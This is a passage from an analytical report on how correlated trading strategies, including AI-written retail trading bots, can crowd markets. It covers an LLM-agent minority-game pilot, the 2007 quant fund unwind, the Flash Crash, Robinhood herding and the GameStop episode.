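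| Frontier agents out of 11 | Frontier result per round | Weaker model's result per round | Frontier advantage | Advantage with private randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.24 |

A single frontier agent lost less than the weaker agents, two or three had no advantage, and six did much worse. By interpolation, the advantage disappeared when frontier agents made up about 13% of the group. The formula predicted 14% from the agents' measured behaviour, though with so few rounds the prediction could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%. When all 11 agents used the frontier model, they lost 0.40 points per round, and 0.26 when all used the weaker one.

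The pilot is weak evidence that the frontier model outsmarted the other players. Its advantage of 0.11 as the only frontier agent had a standard error of 0.13, and the weaker agents were barely predictable. The loss at six frontier agents is easier to explain, because six of 11 players who tend to choose alike will usually be the majority, whatever their reasoning. Similar trading bots also tend to choose alike.

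Traders in the majority lose less consistently in real markets than in this game. A trader who joins a majority of buyers early can profit while the price keeps rising, and long-term shareholders can all gain together if the company does well. The game fits short-term strategies better, because their profit depends on buying and selling before others do. Even for those strategies, crowding depends on the share of money traded on a particular signal, and millions of people could use the same assistant without crowding any one signal.

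### Can randomness restore the advantage?

In the pilot, giving each frontier agent private random numbers to make their choices less alike did not restore their advantage. The correlation between agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but it hardly changed when there were three. The lone agent lost its edge. The smaller loss with six agents comes from a single run.

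One mathematical reason is that the right amount of randomness depends on how crowded the strategy is. In the example with ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, frontier players need no coin flips when their share is below 25%. At 50%, each has to replace just over two-thirds of its choices with coin flips to stay on the winning side. At 90%, each has to replace just over 96%, which means ignoring its model almost entirely.

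A fixed amount of randomness moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. If every frontier player flips a coin half the time, the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. Below the threshold, their advantage shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.5, so players who flip coins when few others share their strategy give up profit and get nothing in return. Above it, they still lose, but by 0.5 points instead of 0.8.

The agents also made little use of the random numbers. One way to use them would have been to choose A whenever the number was below one half. The frontier agents' choices matched that rule in 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, so only about a sixth of their choices seem to have followed the number. The weaker agents also received random numbers and changed their behaviour, which makes the effect on the frontier agents hard to isolate. Chong and colleagues suggest letting agents randomise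 more after recent losses, or mixing models, but have tested neither.

Trading bots involve a similar trade-off. If each of the 20,000 accounts replaced half of its decisions with coin flips, the correlation between two accounts would fall from 0.1 to 0.025, and the standard deviation of the accounts' combined net orders would halve, from $31.6 million to $15.8 million. But each owner would give up about half the profit that the signal offers at a given price. An owner who does this alone loses that profit and hardly reduces the crowding, so owners have little reason to go first.

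A random delay is a smaller change, because the bot keeps its signal and only trades at a different time. Spreading the orders over an hour gives the market time to absorb them and would prevent the worst jumps. The same number of accounts still buy, so under the square-root rule the total price impact stays about the same.

### Speculators who anticipate the crowd

Predictable traders can also lose money to people who study them. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes experiments conducted with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which AI speculators receive information about changes in an asset's value and learn to trade in a simulated market. The speculators are reinforcement-learning algorithms, not language models. They try different actions and gradually favour those that earned the most.

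A basic version of these algorithms learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition. By holding back, the speculators avoided using up their shared information too quickly and kept their profits high without communicating. This happened when random trading was low or high, but not in between. The reduced trading made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

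The researchers then enabled the algorithms to plan ahead. When the asset's value rose, these speculators bought together until the price was too high, then sold gradually as the price returned to its proper level. Their profits came from momentum traders, who buy because a price has been rising.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy until the price reaches $115, and the rise triggers trend-following bots, which push it to $120. The speculators sell to the bots on the way up, and the price then drifts back to $110. A bot that bought at $118 loses about 7%, even though the news did raise the share's value.

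It is hard for several speculators to keep this up. Once the price is far above value, each would profit by selling before the others, and if the bubble never grows large, the others have little chance to punish one who sells early. Dou (2026) reports in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* that the algorithms nevertheless learned to coordinate, using rules that respond when the price crosses certain levels. They could also push a price too low. The destabilising strategies emerged when trend-following was strong.

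When many traders follow textbook rules, their trades are easier to predict. Anyone with free price data can calculate the closing price that would produce a golden cross tomorrow, and stop-losses set 10% below a common purchase price are almost as easy to locate. A speculator would need to know only that many people use the standard settings, not which assistant wrote their bots.

Goldstein argues that these experiments should carry over to real markets because the algorithms can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. That argument applies to the speculators' algorithms, but the researchers chose the other market conditions, including how much money follows trends and how freely other investors can bet against a bubble. The speculators' strategy is profitable only if the trend-followers are large relative to the market. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts, spread over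 many stocks and strategies, would be a poor target in a heavily traded stock, though a group of accounts concentrated in a small stock might be a better one. The strategy would also be harder if the bots followed different rules, because RSI bots would sell as the price rose, and the speculators would have to buy those shares while waiting for the crossover bots to buy.

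## How crowded trades unwind: quantitative funds in August 2007

Traders with similar positions can lose heavily even if no speculator is working against them. If one has to sell, even for unrelated reasons, the sales push prices against the others, whose losses can force them to sell too. This seems to have happened to some of the most successful American hedge funds in the week of 6 August 2007. The funds had used similar methods to build similar portfolios, apparently without copying one another, which makes the week a useful precedent for traders who use similar code.

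### What the funds held

These funds used computer models to choose stocks, usually several hundred at a time. A fund bought shares its model predicted would do better and sold short an equal value of shares predicted to do worse. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, so the position gains when the price falls. This made the fund market-neutral. If it had $100 million on each side and every share fell by 5%, it would lose $5 million on the shares it owned and gain $5 million on its short positions. Its profit came from the difference in returns between the two groups, which was usually small, so funds borrowed money to hold larger positions.

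*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) explains that the portfolios overlapped because managers tested their ideas on the same price histories and found the same patterns, such as a tendency for cheap shares to do well. Many also used the same few commercial programs to measure risk and build portfolios. This is common response as defined in this report, and retail traders who test textbook rules on the same free price data are in a similar position.

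Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy as a stand-in. Every day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better:

Weight of a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / number of shares

Suppose four shares returned 3%, 1%, −1% and −3% yesterday. For every $100 on each side, the strategy buys $75 of the worst share and $25 of the next-worst, and shorts $75 of the best and $25 of the next-best. If half of each move reverses today, it earns $2.50. If each share instead moves half as much in the same direction, it loses $2.50. An RSI bot also bets on a rebound, though it usually has no short positions. The strategy is useful for detecting forced selling because a fund that sells the same shares for days makes yesterday's losers fall again, which causes the strategy to lose money.

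In the simulation, the average daily return shrank from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. These figures ignore trading costs, so actual returns would have been lower, but the decline matches what managers saw. More money was going into the same trades, and funds in the two most relevant categories managed over $160 billion by the start of 2007. Crowding had reduced the profit on each trade, and the obvious way to make up for it was to borrow. To earn 1998's return in 2007, a fund would have needed positions worth almost nine times its own money.

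### Five days in August

Khandani and Lo calculated the strategy's returns both without extra borrowing ($1 long and $1 short for each $1 of the fund's own money) and with positions worth eight times the fund's money.

| Day | Basic strategy | At 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August (implied by the weekly total) | about +0.5% | about +2% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
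| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.72% |

On Tuesday and Wednesday, the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose, and nothing unusual happened in bonds, currencies or commodities. The broader market didn't drop until Thursday, when it fell by nearly 3%. By then the leveraged strategy had lost about a quarter of its money in three days. It recovered most of that loss on Friday.

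Few funds did as well as the weekly total of −1.72%, which adds up the daily returns and so assumes that positions stayed the same size in dollars. A fund that cut its positions after every loss to stay at 8:1 would have lost about 5.5%, because it had less money invested when the strategy rebounded on Friday. One that closed all its positions on Thursday evening would have missed the rebound. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%, and a large Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in the week.

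Goldman's chief financial officer described 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Khandani and Lo reply that a model that makes such events so improbable is wrong. The funds had estimated their risk from calm years that included no example of everyone in a crowded trade exiting at once, and a retail trader's backtest has the same gap.

### One liquidation or several?

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were sold off quickly, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. The sales hurt every fund with similar holdings. On Wednesday and Thursday, many of those funds cut their own positions, by choice or because their lenders required it, and the losses grew.

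Several facts fit the explanation that funds sold shares because of mortgage losses. The stock losses began in a calm market, so general bad news can't explain them. They were worst in some groups of mid-sized companies, whose shares are liquid enough for large funds and mispriced often enough to be worth trading. The timing also fits, because funds usually finish valuing one month's positions a few business days into the next, when they would have had to recognize July's mortgage losses. Prices also rebounded, which is the strongest evidence because they would have stayed down if the sellers had known something bad about the companies.

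In a second paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the start of the unwinding more precisely. They found signs of a short burst of selling on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m. Monday's selling pressure was greatest among financial companies. Portfolios of cheap shares had been losing value throughout July, so some funds may have been selling quietly for weeks.

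The trade records also suggest a second cause, the withdrawal of hedge funds that had been acting much like market makers. The researchers simulated a very fast version of the contrarian strategy, which buys the shares that fell most in the last five minutes and shorts those that rose most. Like a market maker, it earns a little by taking the other side of other people's orders. In the first three days of August it earned an average of 0.04% to 0.07% per five-minute trade. It lost about 0.01% per trade on both Monday and Tuesday, and 0.19% on Wednesday. Khandani and Lo suspect that the hedge funds doing this kind of trading cut back on Wednesday, after two losing days. Official market makers have a duty to keep trading, but hedge funds could stop, and market depth shrank when sellers most needed it. Buying during the sell-off could be profitable, as the positions that the daily strategy took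 on Wednesday gained 8.2% in five days without extra borrowing.

All of this evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions or their lenders' records, so they can't rule out that several managers independently decided to reduce their borrowing and were surprised by the effect of their own sales. It seems well established that there was a crowded exit, but much less certain who started it and whether anyone forced them to.

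The first paper describes a thought experiment in which many large funds buy American shares with odd identification numbers and short those with even ones. The rule is meaningless, but if one fund has to close its positions quickly, the odd-numbered shares fall, the even-numbered ones rise, and the other funds all lose money. A worthless textbook indicator could create the same danger as a good one if enough borrowed money follows it.

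The same strategy showed no stress in August 1998, when Russia's default ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and funds were dumping bonds. Khandani and Lo suggest that similar methods alone did not cause an unwind then because fewer firms traded both bonds and shares than in 2007, less money followed such stock strategies, and the funds borrowed less.

### How a loss becomes a forced sale

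Suppose several funds hold the same shares, worth $500 million in total. They put in $100 million of their own money and borrowed the rest. Their lenders limit holdings to five times the funds' own money. Suppose every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 3%, a straight-line simplification of the square-root rule.

An outsider now sells and lowers the price by 2%. The funds lose $10 million and have $90 million of capital left, which supports only $450 million of holdings. Their shares are worth $490 million, so they have to sell $40 million of them. That lowers the price by another 1.2%, which causes another loss and more sales.

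| Cause of the fall | Price fall | Funds' loss | Own money left | Sales needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's sales | 2.0% | $10.0m | $90.0m | $40.0m |
| First forced sales | 1.2% | $5.4m | $84.6m | $21.6m |
| Second forced sales | 0.65% | $2.7m | $81.9m | $11.0m |
| Third forced sales | 0.33% | $1.3m | $80.5m | $5.4m |
| All later sales | 0.3% | $1.2m | $79.3m | none |

The outsider caused a loss of $10 million, and the funds' own sales doubled it. The fraction of each loss that comes back as a further loss is roughly:

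(leverage limit − 1) × price fall per dollar sold × value of the holdings

In the first round this is 4 × 0.0003 × 450, or 0.54, with money in millions. The rounds shrink as long as the fraction is below 1.

If the same funds hold $800 million of shares at a limit of 8:1, the fraction starts at about 1.4, and the second loss is larger than the first. The rounds shrink only after the funds have sold most of their shares. By then the price is down about 18%, and the funds have about $15 million left of their $100 million. If the price recovered fully, they would get back to only about $42 million, because they sold near the bottom. The funds in the 5:1 example would recover to about $98 million.

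A fund can't escape the losses of an unwind by borrowing less on its own. It earns less in ordinary years, and other funds' forced sales still lower the price of the shares it holds. Khandani and Lo add that an agreement to borrow less wouldn't last, because each manager would gain by breaking it while the others kept to it.

### Why nobody can count the crowd

The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 2009 that sophisticated traders can drift into crowded trades because none of them sees how many others are making the same bet. A trader who thinks a $40 share is worth $50 has no reason to buy it at $51. Momentum traders have no such limit, and the price rise they are following may reflect either good news that the market has yet to absorb or purchases by other momentum traders.

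Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020) model this problem with three groups of investors in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*. Informed investors know the news, momentum investors try to infer it from the price, and sceptics treat every price change as noise. Suppose each group has a third of the money and the news is worth 15%. Purchases by the informed and momentum investors raise the price by 10%. Momentum investors know that the price usually reflects two-thirds of the news, so they correctly infer that the news is worth 15%.

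Suppose momentum investors have half of the money, informed investors still have a third, and nobody has noticed the change. The extra buying raises the price by 20%. The momentum investors apply their usual rule and infer that the news is worth 30%, so the trade looks better to them than before. When everyone learns the true value, the price falls to 15% above its starting point. As the momentum investors' share approaches two-thirds, the overshoot grows without limit.

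A more careful momentum investor would suspect that a very large rise came partly from the crowd's buying, and would buy less. In the model, this caution removes the crashes. A golden-cross bot corresponds to the model's naive investors, because its code buys at the cross whether the price has risen by 10% or 60%.

### Does crowding predict crashes?

Barroso and colleagues tested their model on the holdings that large American institutions have to report. When more institutions were following momentum, the strategy's average returns were lower afterwards, which fits the idea that crowding uses up profits. But crashes were not more likely, and returns were generally less volatile and less prone to extreme losses. Institutions tended to withdraw from the strategy when the risk of feedback was high. The researchers say the 2007 episode depended on lenders withdrawing credit, which they did not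 examine.

Studies of market stress find more danger in crowding. *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022) uses hedge funds' holdings to measure how crowded each stock was. According to an online summary by the same researchers, stocks more exposed to crowding fell further when markets were in distress, and this exposure helped to explain why some funds had unusually large losses. Swedroe, in *Crowded Trades & Tail Risk*, reports that hedge funds would have needed about 18 trading days to exit their holdings in 2004 and 26 in 2016. A slow exit does no harm in a quiet year, which may be why the danger seen in crises doesn't show up in averages.

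This way of measuring crowding also distinguishes it from herding. Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta (2023) point out that herding describes the direction in which a group trades, while crowding depends on how easily the group could exit each stock. Similar traders holding a million shares of Apple may be able to sell them easily, but a million shares of a small company may equal several weeks of trading volume.

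The type of strategy seems to matter too. *Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025) found that crowded reversal strategies, which buy recent losers, were 1.7 to 1.8 times more likely to crash, while crowded momentum strategies were less likely to. Reversal strategies are also the closest to what Khandani and Lo simulated and to an RSI bot. If the finding holds for retail code, bots that buy after prices fall are a greater worry than bots that follow trends, even though the trend-following bots look more reckless.

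Crowding in one strategy may also cost less when other investors follow different ones. If one fund buys 100,000 shares of a stock because it is cheap, and another sells 60,000 the same day because the price has been falling, the market has to absorb only the remaining 40,000. Uppal, DeMiguel and Martin-Utrera, in *What Alleviates Crowding in Factor Investing?*, estimate that this netting raises the amount investors can put into such strategies by 45% and their profits by 22%. Trades that are merely unrelated also partly cancel out.

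Netting gives less protection in a forced sale. A firm that runs a dozen strategies with one pool of borrowed money may have to cut all twelve when any of them loses enough, and shares unrelated to the loss then fall together. The mortgage losses of 2007 probably reached the stock market this way.

### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Quantitative funds have had several smaller unwinds since. IHS Markit's *Short Interest Crowding and Liquidity Crisis* describes one between 13 and 18 March 2020 that, like the one in 2007, lasted only a few days. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) reports that computer-driven funds lost money on both long and short positions in October 2025 as they rushed to close the same trades. Losses on both sides are typical of an unwind, because closing the trades lowers the price of what the crowd owns and raises the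 price of what it has shorted.

The losses continued in 2026. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026) reports that the funds lost around 1% in the first half of January, according to Goldman Sachs, while UBS estimated a 2.8% loss for those that focus on American shares. In March, after the Iran war began, hedge funds had their worst losses in almost a year, which JPMorgan strategists attributed to crowded trades, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Hedge Funds Hit by Worst Drawdown Since April* (2026). In July, bets on AI-related shares reversed. Computer-driven funds lost 3.1% over five trading days and 2.1% in the following week, according to Goldman's figures in Hedgeweek's *Quant funds suffer steepest momentum drawdown since 2023 amid factor rotation*.

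These losses are far smaller than those of August 2007. The explanation for them comes mostly from banks that lend to the funds and see their positions but don't publish that data. Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?* disputes the explanation, arguing that the funds shared exposure to the same market themes and that this doesn't amount to "quant crowding". Acadian is an asset manager that invests with quantitative models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the objection is fair. When AI shares drop, everyone who owns them loses, whether or not some owners' sales forced others to sell. A loss shared by many funds is therefore weaker evidence of an unwind than the pattern of August 2007, when the funds lost heavily in a rising market and recovered within days.

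### The Flash Crash was a different mechanism

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the fall to one large investor's program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

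High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. A five-second halt in futures trading ended the fall.

Other researchers dispute how much that one program mattered. In the regulators' account, the event did not depend on crowded positions or borrowed money. The feedback ran through trading volume, and it lasted minutes because nobody had to repair a balance sheet afterwards. A few thousand identical retail bots could contribute to such an event by selling together at a bad moment, but a pause in trading would be enough to end it. A pause does little for a fund that still has to repay its lender when trading resumes.

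### What carries over to retail bots

Retail traders can borrow as much relative to their own money as the funds did. Many crypto exchanges offer perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. With these, a trader with $1,000 can hold a $10,000 position, which the exchange automatically closes, or liquidates, before the loss exceeds the deposit. If two thousand bots buy at $100 with 10:1 leverage, and the exchange requires a cushion of 0.5% of the position's value, it will liquidate all of them at about $90.50. On 10 and 11 October 2025, the data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of forced liquidations on crypto exchanges within 24 hours, from more than 1.6 million traders. Many presumably had similar positions, but the total doesn't show how many used similar code.

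Borrowing can amplify moves in ordinary shares too. According to a report carried by Euronext (2026), heavy leverage among retail investors, particularly in Korea, made many swings in chipmakers' shares larger this summer.

Someone who buys a call option, the right to buy shares at a fixed price, can lose only what the option cost, so there is no forced sale. But the dealers who sell calls usually protect themselves by holding some of the shares, buying more as the price rises and selling as it falls. A crowd of option buyers can therefore amplify a price move even if they own no shares.

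A stop-loss can start the loop without any borrowing. In the numerical example, the 5:1 lending limit made the funds sell about 8% of their holdings after a 2% fall. A bot with a 10% stop-loss would sell nothing after a 2% fall and its whole position after a 10% fall. A crowd of such bots would therefore sell less than the funds in a small decline but far more in a large one, especially if they shared a trigger price. Retail bots without leverage or a stop-loss would be like the investors who held their positions through August 2007 and had recovered nearly all their losses by Friday. Their owners could still panic and sell, but no lender or code would force them to.

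Shared lenders connect retail traders less than they connect hedge funds. Hedge funds borrow from large banks, which can tighten their terms for many funds at once after a bad week. Retail traders who pay cash for shares have no lender, but those who borrow from the same broker or trade on the same crypto exchange face the same margin rules and can receive margin calls on the same afternoon.

The largest difference is size. The funds in Khandani and Lo's two categories managed over $160 billion before borrowing, about 640 times the $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts. That sum could start the loop only in the stock of a small company or in a small cryptocurrency, but retail traders have moved single stocks sharply, as they did with GameStop in 2021.

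## Retail crowds before AI: Robinhood, GameStop and copy trading

Retail traders' purchases were correlated long before chatbots could write code, and any effect of AI adds to that existing correlation. The most detailed record of these earlier traders comes from Robinhood, which until August 2020 let anyone see how many of its customers held each stock.

### What an app's lists did to buying

From May 2018, the website Robintrack recorded about once an hour how many Robinhood customers held each stock. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compares these counts with the trades of American retail investors in general. On an average day, the ten most-bought stocks accounted for 35% of Robinhood customers' net buying, against 24% for retail investors as a whole. Selling was less concentrated (25% and 14%), probably because people can buy any stock that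 catches their eye but can usually sell only what they own. The counts don't show who traded each stock, so they can't give a pairwise correlation to compare with the one for the German broker's clients.

To find out which stocks Robinhood customers dominated, the researchers used three days in 2020 when the app failed. It was down for the whole of 2 March, for about two hours on 3 March and for an hour and a half on 18 June. Customers of other brokers could still trade, so the drop in retail trading measures what Robinhood's customers would have done. On 2 March it looked like this:

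| Stocks | Usual retail share of trades | Fall during the outage | Part of retail trading that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 12.1% | 0.7 points | 6% |
| 50 most widely held on Robinhood | 14.6% | 5.2 points | 36% |
| 50 most likely to attract attention | 17.7% | 4.9 points | 28% |

The researchers chose the last group with a model that predicts surges of buying from recent price jumps, unusual volume, news and Google searches. Heavy trading probably didn't cause the outage, since volume on 2 March ranked 12th among the 21 trading days around it. Other researchers have since used ChatGPT outages in a similar way to study traders who rely on AI.

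An outage shows what an app's customers trade, but they might have picked the same stocks on any other app. Barber and colleagues examined the app's own influence more directly using its "Top Mover" list, which showed the 20 stocks with the largest percentage moves of the day, up or down. Most other sites list gainers and losers separately and display gainers more prominently. Robinhood customers bought the big losers at least as eagerly as the big gainers, while other retail investors strongly preferred gainers. Among those other investors, a loser drew about 133 fewer net purchases than a gainer of the same rank, roughly the same reduction as when a gainer ranked ten places lower.

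The list also left out companies worth less than $300 million. Stocks just above that line gained clearly more Robinhood holders than stocks just below it with price moves of similar size. When the researchers repeated the comparison at $250 million, where the list had no cutoff, the difference vanished.

Much of this is common response, as this report uses the term. Two customers who never spoke could buy the same stock because the app showed them the same 20 names. The app also offered five chart indicators, compared with 489 at the rival broker TD Ameritrade, so customers had fewer ways to reach different conclusions. An AI assistant that fills the gaps in a vague request narrows choices in a similar way, but in a private conversation.

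The Robinhood app was far from the only influence on what its users bought. Barber and colleagues identified the same number of buying surges among all retail investors, and 73% of them involved the same stocks on the same days as Robinhood's. News, price jumps and forums reached investors whether or not they used Robinhood. A study of AI users would have to subtract this overlap before attributing any similarity in their trades to an assistant.

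### Losses after a surge, and a crowd that did well

Barber and colleagues defined herding episodes by taking all stocks with at least 100 Robinhood holders each day and selecting the 0.5% with the largest percentage increase in holders. They found 4,884 episodes, about nine a day, and the average episode added about 1,100 holders.

The share price rose 14% on the day of an average episode, but 11 of those 14 points came by the opening trade, so anyone who bought later that day had missed most of the rise. Over the next 20 trading days the stocks did 4.7% worse than the market, and almost two-thirds of them lost money. Losses were larger when the number of holders grew more. The average loss was 1.8% when the number grew by at least 10%, and 19.6% in the 45 cases where it grew by at least 750%.

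Stocks that jump often fall back anyway, which could explain some of this loss. But controlling for earlier returns reduced the loss over the first five days only from 3.5% to between 2.6% and 2.9%. Prices also fell after customers rushed into stocks that had dropped overnight. A reversal of an excessive rise can't explain those cases, but the buyers may have slowed the price's response to bad news.

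The losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion. This is consistent with the crowd's own buying having moved the price, since correlated orders move small stocks much more than large ones.

Robinhood accounted for more trading than its assets suggested. According to Barber and colleagues, it held $81 billion for customers and Charles Schwab held $3.8 trillion, but in June 2020 Robinhood's customers made 4.3 million trades a day and Schwab's made 1.8 million. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts may likewise understate how much those accounts trade.

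Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, used the same counts and reached a much more favorable conclusion. He combined the holdings into one portfolio representing the whole crowd. From mid-2018 to mid-2020, it had good timing and earned more than its risk would explain. Customers added to their holdings during the March 2020 crash, with no sign of collective panic or margin calls, and gained when the market recovered. They bought some fashionable stocks, such as cannabis companies, but mostly held big, heavily traded ones.

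The two findings are compatible because the episodes were a small part of what customers owned. They added about 9,000 positions a day to a total that averaged almost 15 million. If every position were the same size, a 4.7% loss on each new one would cost the whole crowd less than 1% a year. Barber and colleagues also found that the crowd's overall performance was indistinguishable from zero after adjusting for risk, which is weaker than Welch's result but does not indicate a large loss.

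A similar split could easily arise among people who use AI assistants. Most might hold Apple and do well, while a minority whose bots all bought the same small stock on the same morning lose heavily. An average over all users would hide the minority's losses.

The evidence on market quality is mixed too. Barber and colleagues cite Ozik, Sadka and Shen, who found that the rise in retail trading during the pandemic generally narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. But Eaton, Green, Roseman and Wu found that volatility fell and liquidity improved when Robinhood's app was down.

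### GameStop in January 2021

The best-known retail crowd trade was in shares of GameStop, a chain of video-game shops. Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’* reports that the number of accounts trading the shares on a given day rose from under 10,000 at the start of January 2021 to almost 900,000 late in the month. Between 8 and 28 January, the price rose about 2,700% from its low to its high. Several hedge funds also bought shares.

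GameStop was an unusual target because so many investors had bet against it. Short sellers had borrowed and sold shares equal to about 123% of the float, the shares available for public trading. The figure can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. When the price of a heavily shorted stock rises, short sellers lose money, and some buy shares to close their positions, which pushes the price up further in what traders call a short squeeze.

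In October 2021, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that short sellers buying shares to cover their positions probably helped to raise the price at times, but were a small part of all buying (SEC, 2021). According to the report, as quoted in Fortune (2021), "it was the positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover" that kept the price up for weeks. The staff could not tell whether the other buyers believed in the company or hoped to squeeze the short sellers.

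In *An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Joshua Mitts and five co-authors challenge how the SEC staff measured short covering. The staff had trading records only from 24 December 2020 and worked out each account's short position by adding up its trades from that date. A fund that sold a million borrowed shares on 10 December and bought them back in late January would have appeared to have no short position, and its purchases would have counted as ordinary buying. The staff also left out the smaller half of the short positions they identified. Both choices make short covering look less important than it was.

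The objection weakens the staff's figure for short covering, but their second argument doesn't depend on that figure. Short interest later fell below 30% of the float while the price stayed high, so something other than short covering must have been holding the price up.

Options are one candidate, because dealers who sell calls hedge by buying more shares as the price rises. Suppose a dealer has sold calls on 100,000 shares, and each call gains 20 cents when the share gains a dollar. The dealer holds 20,000 shares as a hedge. If the price climbs until each call gains 50 cents per dollar, the dealer has to buy another 30,000. A gamma squeeze happens when this buying raises the price enough to force dealers to buy even more. It is named after gamma, the measure of how fast the hedge has to change as the price moves.

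The SEC staff found no evidence of a gamma squeeze in GameStop in January 2021. In a gamma squeeze, dealers who have sold calls buy shares to hedge, which pushes the price up further. Individual customers' options trading in GameStop rose from $58.5 million on 21 January to $2.4 billion on 27 January, but most of the increase came from people buying puts, which gain when the price falls. Dealers were also buying calls rather than selling them.

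Mitts and colleagues reply that puts can produce the same hedging. A dealer who sells puts on 100,000 shares might hedge by selling 50,000 shares short. If the price then rises and the puts become less sensitive to it, the dealer may need a short position of only 20,000, so it buys back 30,000, as in the first example. This is a good answer to the point about puts, though the dealer's initial short selling pushed the price down. It doesn't answer the point about calls, because dealers who have bought calls hedge in the opposite direction, selling as the price rises. The net effect depends on the balance between this buying and selling, and Mitts and colleagues had no access to the records that would show it.

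Baig, Strong and Zaynutdinova (2025), in *Seeking Gamma*, argue that dealers' hedges in GameStop built up from the autumn of 2020, earlier than the month other accounts focus on. The share price rose from $6.68 to $16.56 between September and November. They estimate how many shares dealers must hold as hedges and count a squeeze when the figure stays above 7.5% of a company's shares for at least 22 trading days. They find 15 squeezes among GameStop and similar "meme stocks", and 669 among all US stocks from 2019 to 2023.

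However, the month-long requirement favored stocks that kept rising, because a rising price itself increases the hedges that dealers need. Some of the gains that the researchers attribute to squeezes may therefore have helped to select the stocks. The hedges are also estimates, and how much options contributed to January's peak remains unsettled.

### Why the buying stopped

On 28 January Robinhood and several other brokers stopped customers from buying GameStop and similar stocks. The documented reason is collateral, though many customers suspected that the brokers were protecting hedge funds. Share trades took two days to settle at the time, and the clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers required each broker to deposit money in case a trade failed. Brokers had to deposit more when their customers traded riskier stocks, and Robinhood's customers had crowded into a few highly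 volatile ones.

The clearing house's requirement had exceeded Robinhood's spare capital, which triggered an extra charge of $2.2 billion, according to *Games of hazard*, an article in the trade magazine Risk. The clearing house halved the charge early that morning and dropped it by mid-morning. In between, Robinhood halted purchases of eight stocks. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee found in a June 2022 report that Robinhood would have defaulted on its obligations without the waiver. Across all brokers, the clearing house waived $9.7 billion that day.

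Customers could still sell. A memorandum by Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee describes the result as a market without buyers. GameStop closed 44% lower. The value of Robinhood customers' GameStop shares fell from a peak of $2.6 billion to $1.2 billion the next day.

This part of the episode is the most instructive for understanding correlated bots. Even people who pay cash for their shares depend on a broker, and the broker can run short of money because its customers all bought the same stock. If the broker banned purchases, the bots' stop-losses would keep selling, but it would reject orders from bots that buy after a fall, which would normally cushion the drop.

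### Posts about charts

GameStop's buyers acted on a story about short sellers, but much ordinary retail trading relies on price charts, as simple AI-written strategies do. In *Wisdom or Whims*, Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024) studied how people discuss such trading on StockTwits, a social network for investors. Their sample was 77 million messages about individual companies, written by about 766,000 users between 2012 and 2022. They had GPT-4 label 20,000 messages for signs of chart-based trading, then used the labels to train a smaller model to classify the rest. About a quarter of all messages described a trading strategy, and roughly a third of those described one based on charts.

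Each week, the researchers divided stocks by whether the chart-based posts about them were more or less bullish than usual for the market. Compared with similar companies, the stocks that chart readers liked did 6.48% a year worse than the ones they disliked. When stocks were divided by all the other posts instead, the favoured stocks did 5.33% better. Posts about a company's business, such as its earnings, were on average right about the direction of its stock.

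Bullish chart posts were also associated with herding on Robinhood. A stock was more likely to be among the ten with the fastest growth in holders in weeks when these posts about it were more common, even after controlling for news, earlier returns and the overall volume of posts. Other bullish posts showed no such link. The posts and purchases happened in the same week, so the posts may have drawn in buyers, or recent buyers may have written them. Chen and colleagues think traders probably crowded into the same chart signals, as Stein described.

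Price charts did contain useful information. Chen and colleagues tested a machine-learning signal that other researchers had trained on pictures of five days of prices, and the stocks it favoured beat those it rejected by 10.2% a year. The gap was 13.4% among stocks where the signal contradicted amateurs' chart posts, and there was no reliable gain where the two agreed.

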